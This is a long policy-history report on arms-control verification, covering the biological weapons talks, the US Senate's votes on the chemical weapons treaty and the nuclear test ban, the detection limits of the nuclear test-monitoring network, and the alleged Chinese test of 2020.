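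Even full agreement on the draft would not bring inspections. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation. For verification, it would set up a further working group to develop measures, possibly including legally binding ones, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by a long-standing observer of the talks. In August the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. A Dutch diplomat found compromise wording for most of the list of subjects the new group would discuss.

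The working group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events adds that many governments would be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks, and that some delegates already wonder whether to try a different forum.

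On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw the offer as a meaningful change in a government that had resisted verification proposals since 2001.

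Very little followed. The Trench reports that the United States submitted no paper explaining the proposal to the meetings of December 2025. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on the only day of the convention's annual meeting, which Russia had cut short by blocking the agenda. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments to fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and trace the source of an attack. He discussed verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI.

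Some of these uses could help with monitoring. Software that compared purchases, publications and declarations across many countries might detect something like Iraq's surplus growth medium much sooner than people did. But it would need data that governments are not obliged to provide, and someone would still have to visit the suspicious site. Fluegel found enthusiasts and sceptics among the experts, but none who thought AI alone could fill the verification gap. Some now doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment can make both medicines and weapons.

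### A warning, and a missed improvement

The Soviet programme is a strong reason not to rely on a promise that nobody can check. The Soviet Union broke the convention for well over a decade, and the West learned the extent of the violation only because an insider defected. Any government considering a similar treaty should assume that its own intelligence services could miss a programme of that size.

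People who cite this case often draw too broad a lesson from it, because the United States gave up nothing it wanted to keep. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and the Soviet programme, despite its size, never gave Moscow a usable advantage. An unverified treaty would be far more dangerous if it covered a weapon that the parties valued and could not replace.

The complaint about perfectionism applies only partly to the 2001 rejection of the protocol. In objecting that the protocol would miss determined cheats, the administration compared it with a system that nobody knew how to build, although the actual alternative was no inspectors at all. In objecting that secrets were at risk, the administration properly weighed harms against benefits, even if it exaggerated the harms. But a government that rejects a flawed system in the hope of a better one should be able to say where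 the better one will come from. Twenty-five years later, the convention's members are still negotiating over whether to set up a group to discuss a better system.

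## The Senate's votes on the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and the test ban in 1999

For chemical weapons, the United States accepted most of what it later refused for biological ones: compulsory declarations, routine factory visits and short-notice inspections. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, although officials conceded that small-scale cheating could go undetected. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and opponents complained that small tests could go undetected. Most senators voted on both treaties, so comparing the votes helps show how much that complaint mattered.

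### Inspectors for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to make, stockpile or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. President George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. Its inspectors work for an organisation in The Hague and have three main tasks:

- They check each member's declared stocks and weapons factories, and watch the destruction.
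- They make routine visits to civilian plants that handle chemicals with possible military uses.
- They carry out challenge inspections when one member suspects another. These can take place at any site, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The organisation's council of 41 states can stop one only if 31 of them vote against it within twelve hours.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state facing a challenge inspection can bargain over what the inspectors see, and can keep them outside the site for four and a half days after they arrive in the country. A 1993 US intelligence estimate concluded that a determined state could use these rules to protect a small secret programme. James Woolsey, President Clinton's first CIA director, told senators in 1994 that he did not have high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. General John Shalikashvili, then chairman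 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that even a ton of chemical agent might matter militarily in some circumstances.

Opponents also pointed out that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not joined. Russia had signed, but one of its chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed that it was secretly developing new nerve agents. The Clinton administration replied that American intelligence agencies would have to look for chemical weapons with or without a treaty, and that the treaty's declarations and inspections would give them more information.

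The treaty also required the United States to give up little. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of almost the whole American stockpile, so rejecting the treaty would have left other countries free to keep weapons that the United States was giving up anyway. American chemical companies wanted the treaty too, because its members would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out.

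### The conditions that won votes

The administration spent months negotiating with Republican senators and accepted more than twenty conditions. One required a search warrant if an American company refused to admit inspectors. Another barred sending samples taken in the United States abroad for analysis. A 1998 law went further and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow. Senators had complained that inspectors would miss violations, but these restrictions gave other governments a precedent for obstructing inspectors.

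Another proposed condition would have delayed ratification until the president certified that the convention was effectively verifiable. Woolsey's testimony would have made it hard to certify this honestly. The Senate struck the condition by roughly two to one, knowingly accepting a treaty that might not meet the standard of the 1980s. Clinton promised to withdraw from the treaty if other members used it as cover for spreading chemical weapons technology. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then voted for it, one of 29 Republicans who joined all 45 Democrats in favour.

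Later events partly supported both sides. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons and used chemical weapons again, and in 2018 Russian agents attempted an assassination in England with a nerve agent of the kind Mirzayanov had described. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Some members cheated on a small scale, as opponents had predicted, and people died, but the cheating did not change the military balance with the United States.

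### Twelve days in October 1999

Clinton signed the test ban in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked him to relent. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business.

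The Democrats did not know that Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had been collecting votes against the test ban treaty since the spring. Opponents needed only 34 to defeat it. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, an account by Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition of groups supporting the treaty, reports that Kyl said he had them by 14 September. By the end of the month he had 42.

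Lott then offered the Democrats a vote within days. They had demanded one so publicly that they found it hard to refuse, and they feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until 2001. On 1 October they accepted 14 hours of general debate, with one amendment for each party. The White House complained that the Senate had held 23 days of committee hearings on the INF Treaty and 19 on START. The test ban had three, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee.

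The hearings dealt with detection and with whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests. The government planned to replace testing with "stockpile stewardship", a programme of computer simulations, laboratory experiments and warhead inspections that cost $4.5 billion a year.

| Witnesses | Position | Main testimony |
|---|---|---|
| William Cohen (defence secretary), General Hugh Shelton (chairman of the Joint Chiefs) and General Shalikashvili (his predecessor) | For | Some small tests might go undetected, but they would not matter militarily. The country could withdraw if it lost confidence in an essential warhead. |
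| James Schlesinger, former defence secretary | Against | Confidence in untested warheads would decline, stewardship would not be fully working for ten years, and the ban was permanent. |
| Bill Richardson, energy secretary | For | Stewardship would work. |
| Directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories | For, with conditions | The country was entering "uncharted waters" and nobody could guarantee success. |
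| Richard Garwin, physicist | For | Parts remade to their original specifications would work as well as new ones. |

Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, testified that tests below a kiloton could help with some weapon designs and that monitors would probably never be able to identify such tests as nuclear.

### What the monitors could and could not detect

The United States interpreted the test ban treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Kyl warned that other countries might decide it allowed hydronuclear experiments, which can release less nuclear energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. Instruments outside the test site were unlikely to detect such an experiment.

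The test ban treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations. Kyl told the Senate that the network was designed to detect explosions of one kiloton or more if nobody tried to hide them (Congressional Record, 1999). He said a state could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 70 by setting off its bomb in a large cavity, so that a 1,000-ton explosion would look like a 14-ton one. Helms instead multiplied the detection threshold and claimed that tests of up to 60 kilotons could escape the network.

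Both the detection limit and the muffling factor were open to dispute. Shalikashvili (2001), in *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a review that he carried out for Clinton after the vote, gave lower detection limits for the finished network. He also thought a cheat should expect a muffling factor of only 10 to 30 if there were scientific seismometers nearby. Multiplying each limit by each factor gives the largest test that a state might hide:

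| Smallest unhidden test detected | Signal cut by 10 | Signal cut by 30 | Signal cut by 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tons (opponents' figure) | 10 kilotons | 30 kilotons | 70 kilotons |
| 500 tons (Shalikashvili, all continents) | 5 kilotons | 15 kilotons | 35 kilotons |
| 200 tons (Shalikashvili, established northern test sites) | 2 kilotons | 6 kilotons | 14 kilotons |
| 10 tons (Shalikashvili, Russia's Arctic test site) | 0.1 kilotons | 0.3 kilotons | 0.7 kilotons |

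The largest figures are unrealistic. The volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the explosion, so hiding Helms's 60 kilotons would require a cavity about sixty times as large as hiding one kiloton would. Radioactive gas could also leak out and reveal the test. Given these difficulties, Shalikashvili concluded that even an experienced nuclear power was unlikely to hide a test above one or two kilotons. Senator Daniel Akaka of Hawaii, a supporter, told the Senate he believed monitors would detect any test, but Cohen had conceded that they would miss some hidden ones.

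On 3 October *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The CIA could not tell whether Russia had carried out two tests at its Arctic site the month before. Senator John Ashcroft of Missouri quoted the article in the Congressional Record as proof that the treaty was unverifiable. Helms added that Vice President Al Gore, as a senator in 1988, had thought that even a ban on tests above one kiloton would push verification to the limit, and had asked for a threshold of five kilotons.

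Clinton acknowledged that such small tests were hard to detect but said the treaty would give the United States new ways to look for them, including on-site inspections. Opponents considered the inspections weak, because at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's council would have to approve each one and the inspected country could close off up to 50 square kilometres. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless two-thirds of the council objected, which would have been closer to the rule for chemical weapons. Senator John McCain doubted that 30 countries so different from one another would agree, and quoted Fred Iklé's question about what happens after detection. Shalikashvili replied that allies, and neighbours worried about a test in their own region, would supply the votes if the American evidence was reasonable.

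### Which secret tests would matter?

Supporters of the test ban argued, as Harold Brown had in 1979, that cheating too small to detect was also too small to matter, so monitors did not have to catch every test. Kimball wrote that a test below a few hundred tons could not show whether a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon would work. According to Shalikashvili, the established nuclear powers would need tests of more than several kilotons to make any major advance. He thought that Russia might use smaller tests to improve the safety or reliability of its existing weapons, or to develop another short-range weapon, but that none of this would threaten the American deterrent.

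Kyl rejected the premise by counting any test as militarily significant if it gave a country information that helped it maintain its weapons or build better ones. Almost every successful test does that, so under his definition a zero-yield ban could be verified only if monitors could detect explosions of almost any size. Helms called a zero-yield ban "by definition, unverifiable".

Other opponents had more specific evidence. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah called 500-ton tests militarily significant, and Helms quoted a 1995 statement by the American laboratory directors that a series of such tests would significantly reduce the technical risks of maintaining the US stockpile. Such a series would presumably have helped Russia maintain its weapons too, but keeping old weapons working does not change the balance between two countries that each have thousands of warheads. Hatch and Helms showed that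 a country might gain something by testing in secret, but not that it would gain enough to endanger the United States.

The argument about hostile smaller states was weaker still. Kyl, McCain and Ashcroft stressed that a country could build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States had done with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. If so, Iran or North Korea would not need a secret test to build its first bomb. Secret testing could help them make a weapon small enough to fit on a missile, but Shalikashvili thought the tests required would run a significant risk of detection.

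Senator Arlen Specter, one of the few Republican supporters of the test ban, admitted in the Congressional Record that monitors would miss some small tests. He called the decision a balance of risks and asked whether the United States would be better off with the treaty or without it. Many opponents could have accepted that comparison and still opposed the treaty, because they thought it would harm the United States more than any undetected test would.

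### Warheads, permanence and party

Six former defence secretaries, including Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote to the Senate urging it to reject the test ban treaty. They asked senators to focus on "one dominant, inescapable result": without testing, confidence in American nuclear weapons would decline over the decades, and deterrence would suffer. Robert Smith of New Hampshire, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the arsenal, said he was most worried about the warheads' safety and reliability. He said the "linchpin" of the treaty was whether they would last under a permanent ban, and that he would not accept any risk.

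When Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison (1999) said "Close is not good enough" in *Senate Floor Speech*, she was talking about the warheads, though the line sounds like a demand for perfect detection. She had just recalled a 1997 hearing at which Shalikashvili said he did not know whether stewardship would remove the need for tests. She raised detection as a separate concern, and said senators could not approve the treaty unless they were satisfied on both.

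The fear about warheads had some basis. Kyl cited official figures that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Kimball replied with a laboratory study of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than one per cent of them, nearly all in old designs since retired, and routine inspection had found the rest. The day after they testified, the three directors wrote that they were confident a properly funded programme could maintain the deterrent without tests, although nobody could promise it would do so indefinitely.

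Because the ban was permanent, senators had to judge this risk over an indefinite future. To reassure them, Clinton offered six "safeguards". Under one of them, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the ban if officials could no longer certify a vital type of warhead. Smith didn't believe any president would withdraw, and pointed out that the United States had never left the ABM Treaty. Two years later, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave that treaty.

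Party politics also mattered. The Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial that February. Conservatives had attacked Lott for supporting the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, and he did not want to go through that again. The White House had done little to win over senators before October, and it could not repeat the slow bargaining over conditions that had worked for the chemical treaty.

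Once Clinton's supporters realised they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay. Clinton asked for one too, but he refused to rule out bringing the treaty back before he left office. Changing the schedule required every senator's consent, and Kyl, Helms and a few others refused. The Democrats' last chance was a procedural vote on 13 October, which needed only a simple majority. All 55 senators on the Republican side voted to go ahead, including the four Republicans who supported the treaty, because Lott had made the vote a test of loyalty. The treaty then failed, with Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voting "present".

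The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*, a commentary by an opponent, denied that the rejection was partisan and pointed to moderates such as Richard Lugar, who usually supported arms control but voted no on the merits. Lugar did object to the treaty itself, but he also complained of an "abrupt and truncated" process and said many senators knew little about the treaty.

### How many votes could better detection have won?

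The test ban treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. George Bunn, in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, thought only a dozen or so Republicans were irreconcilably opposed to limits on American weapons, which would have left many other votes to be won. At least 20 of the senators who wanted a postponement went on to vote against the treaty, so supporters would have had to persuade nearly all of them.

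Detection alone would not have won Senate approval of the test ban. McCain said he would consider a ban once the government had both a proven substitute for testing and a credible system of verification. Hatch said the time to consider one would come when stockpile stewardship provided as much knowledge as testing did. By their own reasoning, Smith and Hutchison would have had to vote no even if monitors could have detected every nuclear explosion. Three weeks before the hearings began, Kyl already had enough votes to defeat the treaty.

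Twenty-nine Republican senators voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. Only four Republicans had left the Senate by the 1999 vote, so more than 20 of the 29 must have voted against the test ban, and their support would have been enough to approve it. These senators had accepted the risk of hidden nerve gas two years earlier, though a ton of it is surely easier to hide than a nuclear explosion of several hundred tons. The larger difference between the treaties was that the test ban would restrict weapons the United States intended to keep, though the senators may also have thought secret nuclear tests more dangerous than secret stocks of nerve gas.

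Perfect detection would probably have changed a few votes and made it easier for moderates to defend the treaty at home, but it very likely would not have changed 19 votes.

A less restrictive treaty might have done better in the Senate. Hutchison preferred the older American policy of banning only large tests. Monitors could detect those, and the United States would have remained free to check its warheads with small ones. American negotiators had at first wanted to allow some very small tests and an easy exit after ten years, but other governments resisted. After the vote Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to the first President Bush, proposed reopening the text along these lines. Kimball thought that impractical for a treaty with 155 signatories. The preference for a ban on large tests suggests that for some opponents the verification complaint was more than a pretext.

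### Shalikashvili's review and the Heritage reply

In January 2000 Clinton asked Shalikashvili, by then retired, to consult senators and look for ways to meet their objections. Shalikashvili reported a year later that the test ban treaty was still in the national interest. He thought monitoring would deter even tests too small to detect reliably, especially because most secret programmes would need several tests. He recommended more money for detecting tests, closer attention to ageing warheads, and a joint review by the president and the Senate every ten years, with withdrawal as an option if serious problems emerged.

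Baker Spring responded for the Heritage Foundation in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2001). He began by recalling that the Senate had thought the treaty unverifiable, but his eight reasons for rejecting Shalikashvili's review all concerned American forces rather than detection. Spring argued that only tests could reveal some defects, that the country might need new kinds of warhead, and that it now relied on nine types, down from 30, so one fault could disable a large part of the arsenal. He also expected officials to play down problems with warheads to avoid leaving the treaty, and thought a review every ten years would not stop them.

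That last argument was reasonable, since a government that has staked its prestige on a treaty has a motive to ignore bad news. Some of the technical fears have faded. In 1999 Schlesinger cited an estimate that the plutonium cores of some warheads would last only 35 years. Shalikashvili reported a consensus that they would last at least 50 to 60, and in 2006 the government raised the figure to at least 85.

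Spring also suggested a separate treaty under which countries would build monitoring stations together without banning tests. He evidently thought the stations were worth having even though they could not detect everything, and he objected to the ban itself.

### Did a demand for airtight verification defeat the test ban?

Kyl and Helms demanded airtight verification, which no zero-yield test ban could provide. But some opponents had other reasons for rejecting the treaty, so the 1999 vote only partly supports critics of such demands.

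But other issues mainly decided the votes. Most of the opponents whose speeches set out conditions for a future test ban wanted assurance about American warheads, with or without better monitoring. The rushed timetable left no chance to bargain with them. Some of them demanded perfect reliability, which is a different standard from airtight verification but also an impossible one. Smith would accept no risk and Hutchison wanted a guarantee, but no director of a weapons laboratory could honestly have given one, and even regular testing would not have removed all doubt.

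The effects of the Senate's rejection of the test ban are easy to exaggerate. Clinton kept the American moratorium on testing, and his successors continued it for the next quarter of a century, so the country still went without tests, the outcome the treaty's opponents had feared. The United States did not gain the right to request inspections in Russia or China, but Senate approval alone would not have secured it, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. In 1999 three of those states, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had not even signed. The United States clearly lost the ability to press them to join a treaty that its own Senate had accepted.

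## What nuclear test monitoring has detected since 1999

The Senate's vote did not stop work on the network meant to police the test ban. The International Monitoring System had three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 by February 2011, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review from the US National Academies. The body that runs the network from Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization or CTBTO (2026), now counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The plan consists of 16 laboratories and 321 stations of four types:

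| Sensors | Planned stations | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves through the ground from explosions and earthquakes |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which at least 40 also measure radioactive xenon gas | Dust and gas that the wind carries away from an explosion |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear, mainly from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |

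The CTBTO gives its members the data and leaves them to decide whether anyone has broken the treaty.

The network's design is older than the treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, seismologists from many countries who met in Geneva from 1976, spent two decades developing and testing the design's main ideas. Daley cites their work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. A trial network of roughly the final size began operating on 1 January 1995, almost two years before the treaty opened for signature, and located about 100,000 events in its first five years.

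### How small a test can the network detect?

Opponents of the test ban in 1999 assumed that the network would miss unhidden tests below one kiloton. That figure was the planners' informal goal, but the network they designed was much more sensitive. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) calculated that the finished seismic network would detect explosions of 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. The National Research Council notes that this study described the technical position at the time of the Senate vote, so the senators were working from a figure that was already out of date.

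The planners had relied mostly on seismic waves that travel thousands of kilometres through the deep earth. Closer stations also receive "regional" waves through the crust, which are harder to interpret but reveal much smaller explosions. Recordings from Central Asia became available after the Soviet collapse, and seismologists used regional waves to find 26 nuclear explosions at the Kazakh test site, most of them below a kiloton, that nobody in the West had recognised at the time.

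The 2012 review gave separate limits for monitoring by distant stations of the international network and by regional stations within about 1,600 kilometres. Many of the regional stations belong to earthquake researchers.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Unhidden test | In a hard-rock cavity | In a salt cavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 10% | 6 tons | 0.1–0.2 kilotons | 0.4 kilotons |
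| Regional stations | 90% | 20 tons | 0.4–0.9 kilotons | 1.6 kilotons |
| Distant stations: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 10% | 40 tons | 0.7–1.4 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
| Distant stations: same regions | 90% | 90 tons | 1.7–3.6 kilotons | 6.2 kilotons |
| Distant stations: rest of the world | 10% | 90 tons | 1.8–3.6 kilotons | 6.2 kilotons |
| Distant stations: rest of the world | 90% | 200 tons | 4–9 kilotons | 16 kilotons |

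A government that wants to cheat will care most about the 10 per cent rows, since it is unlikely to plan a test that monitors would probably catch. But a tester with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one explosion has only a 73 per cent chance of hiding three.

The salt column is mostly theoretical. Its figures are based on a cavity weakening the signal by a factor of 70, which the United States achieved once, in 1966, with an explosion of 0.38 kilotons in a cavity left by a much larger nuclear test. The Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity in 1976. That cavity weakened the signal by a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Nobody has ever tested a nuclear weapon in a hard-rock cavity, where the high-pressure gas would tend to leak through cracks in the rock.

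The 2002 study allowed for these difficulties and concluded that a state could not reliably hide a test above one or two kilotons. The National Research Council put the limit at a few kilotons worldwide and at most a few hundred tons in well-monitored places. The 60-kiloton test that Senator Helms feared would look like one of about 860 tons even if it were muffled by a factor of 70. That is more than nine times the size that distant stations in Asia would probably detect.

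### North Korea's six tests

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's only real trials since 1999. The first test, in October 2006, had a yield below one kiloton, and 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected radioactive xenon from the explosion. The second test, in May 2009, had a yield of a few kilotons, and 61 seismic stations recorded it. Nobody reported any radioactive gas from the second test, so the evidence that it was nuclear was less direct.

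North Korea's last four nuclear tests were larger than its first two. Estimates for the 2013 and 2016 tests mostly fall between 5 and 25 kilotons, and most estimates for the last test, in September 2017, are above 100 kilotons. The CTBTO confirms that its system detected all six.

These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and has few earthquakes to confuse with them. Even so, the first two tests came close to meeting the CTBTO's standard criteria for setting aside events that look like earthquakes. The CTBTO changed the criteria in 2010.

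### Experiments below the network's reach

Monitoring still cannot detect hydronuclear experiments, which release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The National Research Council warns that even instruments at the site might not distinguish a hydronuclear experiment from a subcritical one, which is lawful and produces no self-sustaining chain reaction.

The main verification objection of 1999 therefore still applies. In *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (2011) called a zero-yield ban as unverifiable as ever. He quoted Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official then promoting the treaty, who admitted that a country might carry out a test too small to detect, though she thought this far-fetched. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* makes the same complaint, using the National Research Council's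 own limits.

Both are right about detection, but the same review could not identify any significant advantage to a state from tests below one ton. Russia might gain the most, because the Soviet Union carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments and used them in its weapons development. Such tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile but would be unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities.

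Russia may also not always have understood the ban as the United States does. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed experiments that released less than a ton of nuclear energy as laboratory work rather than weapons tests. The State Department concluded in 2011 that all five recognised nuclear powers had agreed to ban tests of any yield. But in May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. He published no evidence, and Russia denied the claim.

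### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The State Department also raised concerns about China in 2019, but did not conclude that it had broken its commitments. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the department's under secretary for arms control, told a meeting in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, using cavities to hide them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. China called the accusation groundless.

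The CTBTO replied the same day that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact minute and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then said it had recorded two very small events at that minute, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell from these data alone what had caused them. It says its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far below that level. The 500-ton figure is more cautious than the National Research Council's limits for detection.

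The review's formula for small explosions in geology like that of Lop Nur, China's old test site, is m = 4.45 + log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 then implies an unhidden explosion of about 20 tons. China tested in granite and other hard rock at Lop Nur. According to the review, a cavity in such rock should weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. The same signal could therefore come from a hidden test of 400 to 800 tons, which fits the American account. It could also come from a small earthquake.

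NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found that the signal had the strong compression waves typical of an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when there is only one good recording. NORSAR seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence". CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in the satellite images that supported or disproved the allegation.

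The American government may be withholding better evidence. The National Research Council warned that secrecy limits how the United States can use its own monitoring in diplomacy, and it valued the international network partly because it gives every government the same data. In this case the shared data were too weak to persuade anyone who did not already trust the American government.

If the test took place, it might have been worth hiding. Liang cites the 2012 review's judgement that tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs and prove that a compact weapon works. That is much more than a hydronuclear experiment offers, although China already had a working arsenal.

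### American testing policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, which has not tested since 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow, which would give them a chance to catch up with American knowledge. DiNanno mentioned Trump's announcement immediately before accusing China. China's foreign ministry said that Washington was inventing a pretext.

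The U.S. government had announced no nuclear explosion by early October 2026. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the kind of hidden testing that Washington attributes to China. In 2012 the National Research Council had recommended research on cavity explosions because few measurements existed.

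### What inspectors could add

Inspectors could find out whether an explosion detected by its seismic waves was nuclear. Under the treaty they could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which could be extended by 70. They could fly over the area, listen for aftershocks, sample the air and soil for radioactive gases and, with separate approval, drill. The National Research Council thought an unhindered inspection in the right place would very probably find evidence of a test with a yield above about 100 tons.

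Testing in a cavity would not hide an explosion from inspectors as it does from seismometers, because the amount of radioactive material depends on the true yield. A cavity might even let more radioactive gas escape, since an ordinary explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock in ways that help seal the gas in.

An inspection at Lop Nur would still have faced two difficulties. The radioactive gases from a test decay, and inspectors would probably need to arrive within about 150 days of a one-kiloton test to detect them. But the American accusation came more than five years after the event. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are also almost 60 kilometres apart, while the treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction.

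Nobody can request such an inspection yet, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. The United States and China therefore cannot use a treaty inspection to support or rebut the US claim that China cheated at a particular site.

The United States and China could arrange visits to each other's nuclear sites without the treaty. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. If they included test sites, instruments left there could help detect the smallest experiments. In an American trial, seismometers about a kilometre away easily recorded a subcritical experiment that used only a few kilograms of explosive.

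### Which predictions of 1999 held?

Opponents greatly exaggerated how large a test a country could hide. General Shalikashvili's estimate of one or two kilotons has held up well. He also estimated that monitoring could detect unhidden tests at Russia's Arctic site down to 10 tons, and the 2012 review gave a range of 5 to 15 tons.

Opponents of the test ban treaty were right that no foreseeable network could verify a ban on nuclear explosions of every yield. Senator Kyl raised the problem of hydronuclear experiments in 1999, before monitoring improved. But the improvement made little difference to committed opponents. In 2011, when the network had grown from three stations to more than 260, Spring wrote that nothing had happened in twelve years to make the treaty more palatable.

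Supporters of the test ban had predicted that tests too small to detect would not matter militarily. The National Research Council broadly agreed, and knew of nothing another country could gain from secret tests that would require the United States to resume testing. Supporters did not foresee how much suspected small tests could matter politically. An ambiguous tremor equivalent to about 20 tons of explosive became part of an American argument for ending a testing moratorium that had lasted more than thirty years.

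## Research on why states reject or accept verification, 1999–2026

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the American political scientist Nancy Gallagher offered an explanation for why better seismometers would not settle the argument over the test ban. The book grew out of her doctoral thesis, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). Later researchers have looked for causes outside domestic politics, in what inspections reveal and in the weapons themselves.

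### Gallagher: evidence sets the range and politics chooses

In Daley's summary, Gallagher holds that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable verification standards, but the choice within that range is political. Seismologists can estimate how likely a network is to miss a small nuclear test, but their estimates can't determine whether a government should accept that risk.

Gallagher distinguished the "logical" politics of verification from the "practical" politics. The logical politics arise because no higher authority reliably decides who has complied, so governments have to judge one another even when they all want the treaty to work. The practical politics arise because people use arguments about verification to get the result they already wanted.

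She concluded from the test-ban talks that governments agree on verification when the most important people at home and abroad want the treaty and think workable monitoring won't cost too much. She gave two reasons for failure. Each superpower insisted on checking the other itself, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy. Opponents of arms control also made the real difficulties of verification worse in order to block agreements.

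Opponents of an agreement often find it easier to argue publicly that another country could conceivably cheat than that their own should keep the weapon. If monitoring improves, they can point to a smaller violation that might still go undetected.

Hesitant supporters can use the same uncertainty to demand concessions before they vote for a treaty, as Republican senators did when they won more than twenty conditions on the chemical weapons treaty. A government that needs their votes may then ask its rival for more inspections than its own experts think necessary. Committed supporters exaggerate too. SIPRI's *Verification*, from the 1980s, complained of both enthusiasts who reassured the public that satellites could read car number plates from 200 kilometres up and "professional fear-mongers" with bizarre evasion scenarios.

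Van der Vink and Paine (1993) found further evidence of such tactics in the 1980s talks on limiting the size of nuclear tests. They thought the talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends, but they also credited the talks with new verification procedures and a change in attitudes to Soviet compliance. A demand for stricter verification can therefore improve monitoring even if the people who made it had other motives.

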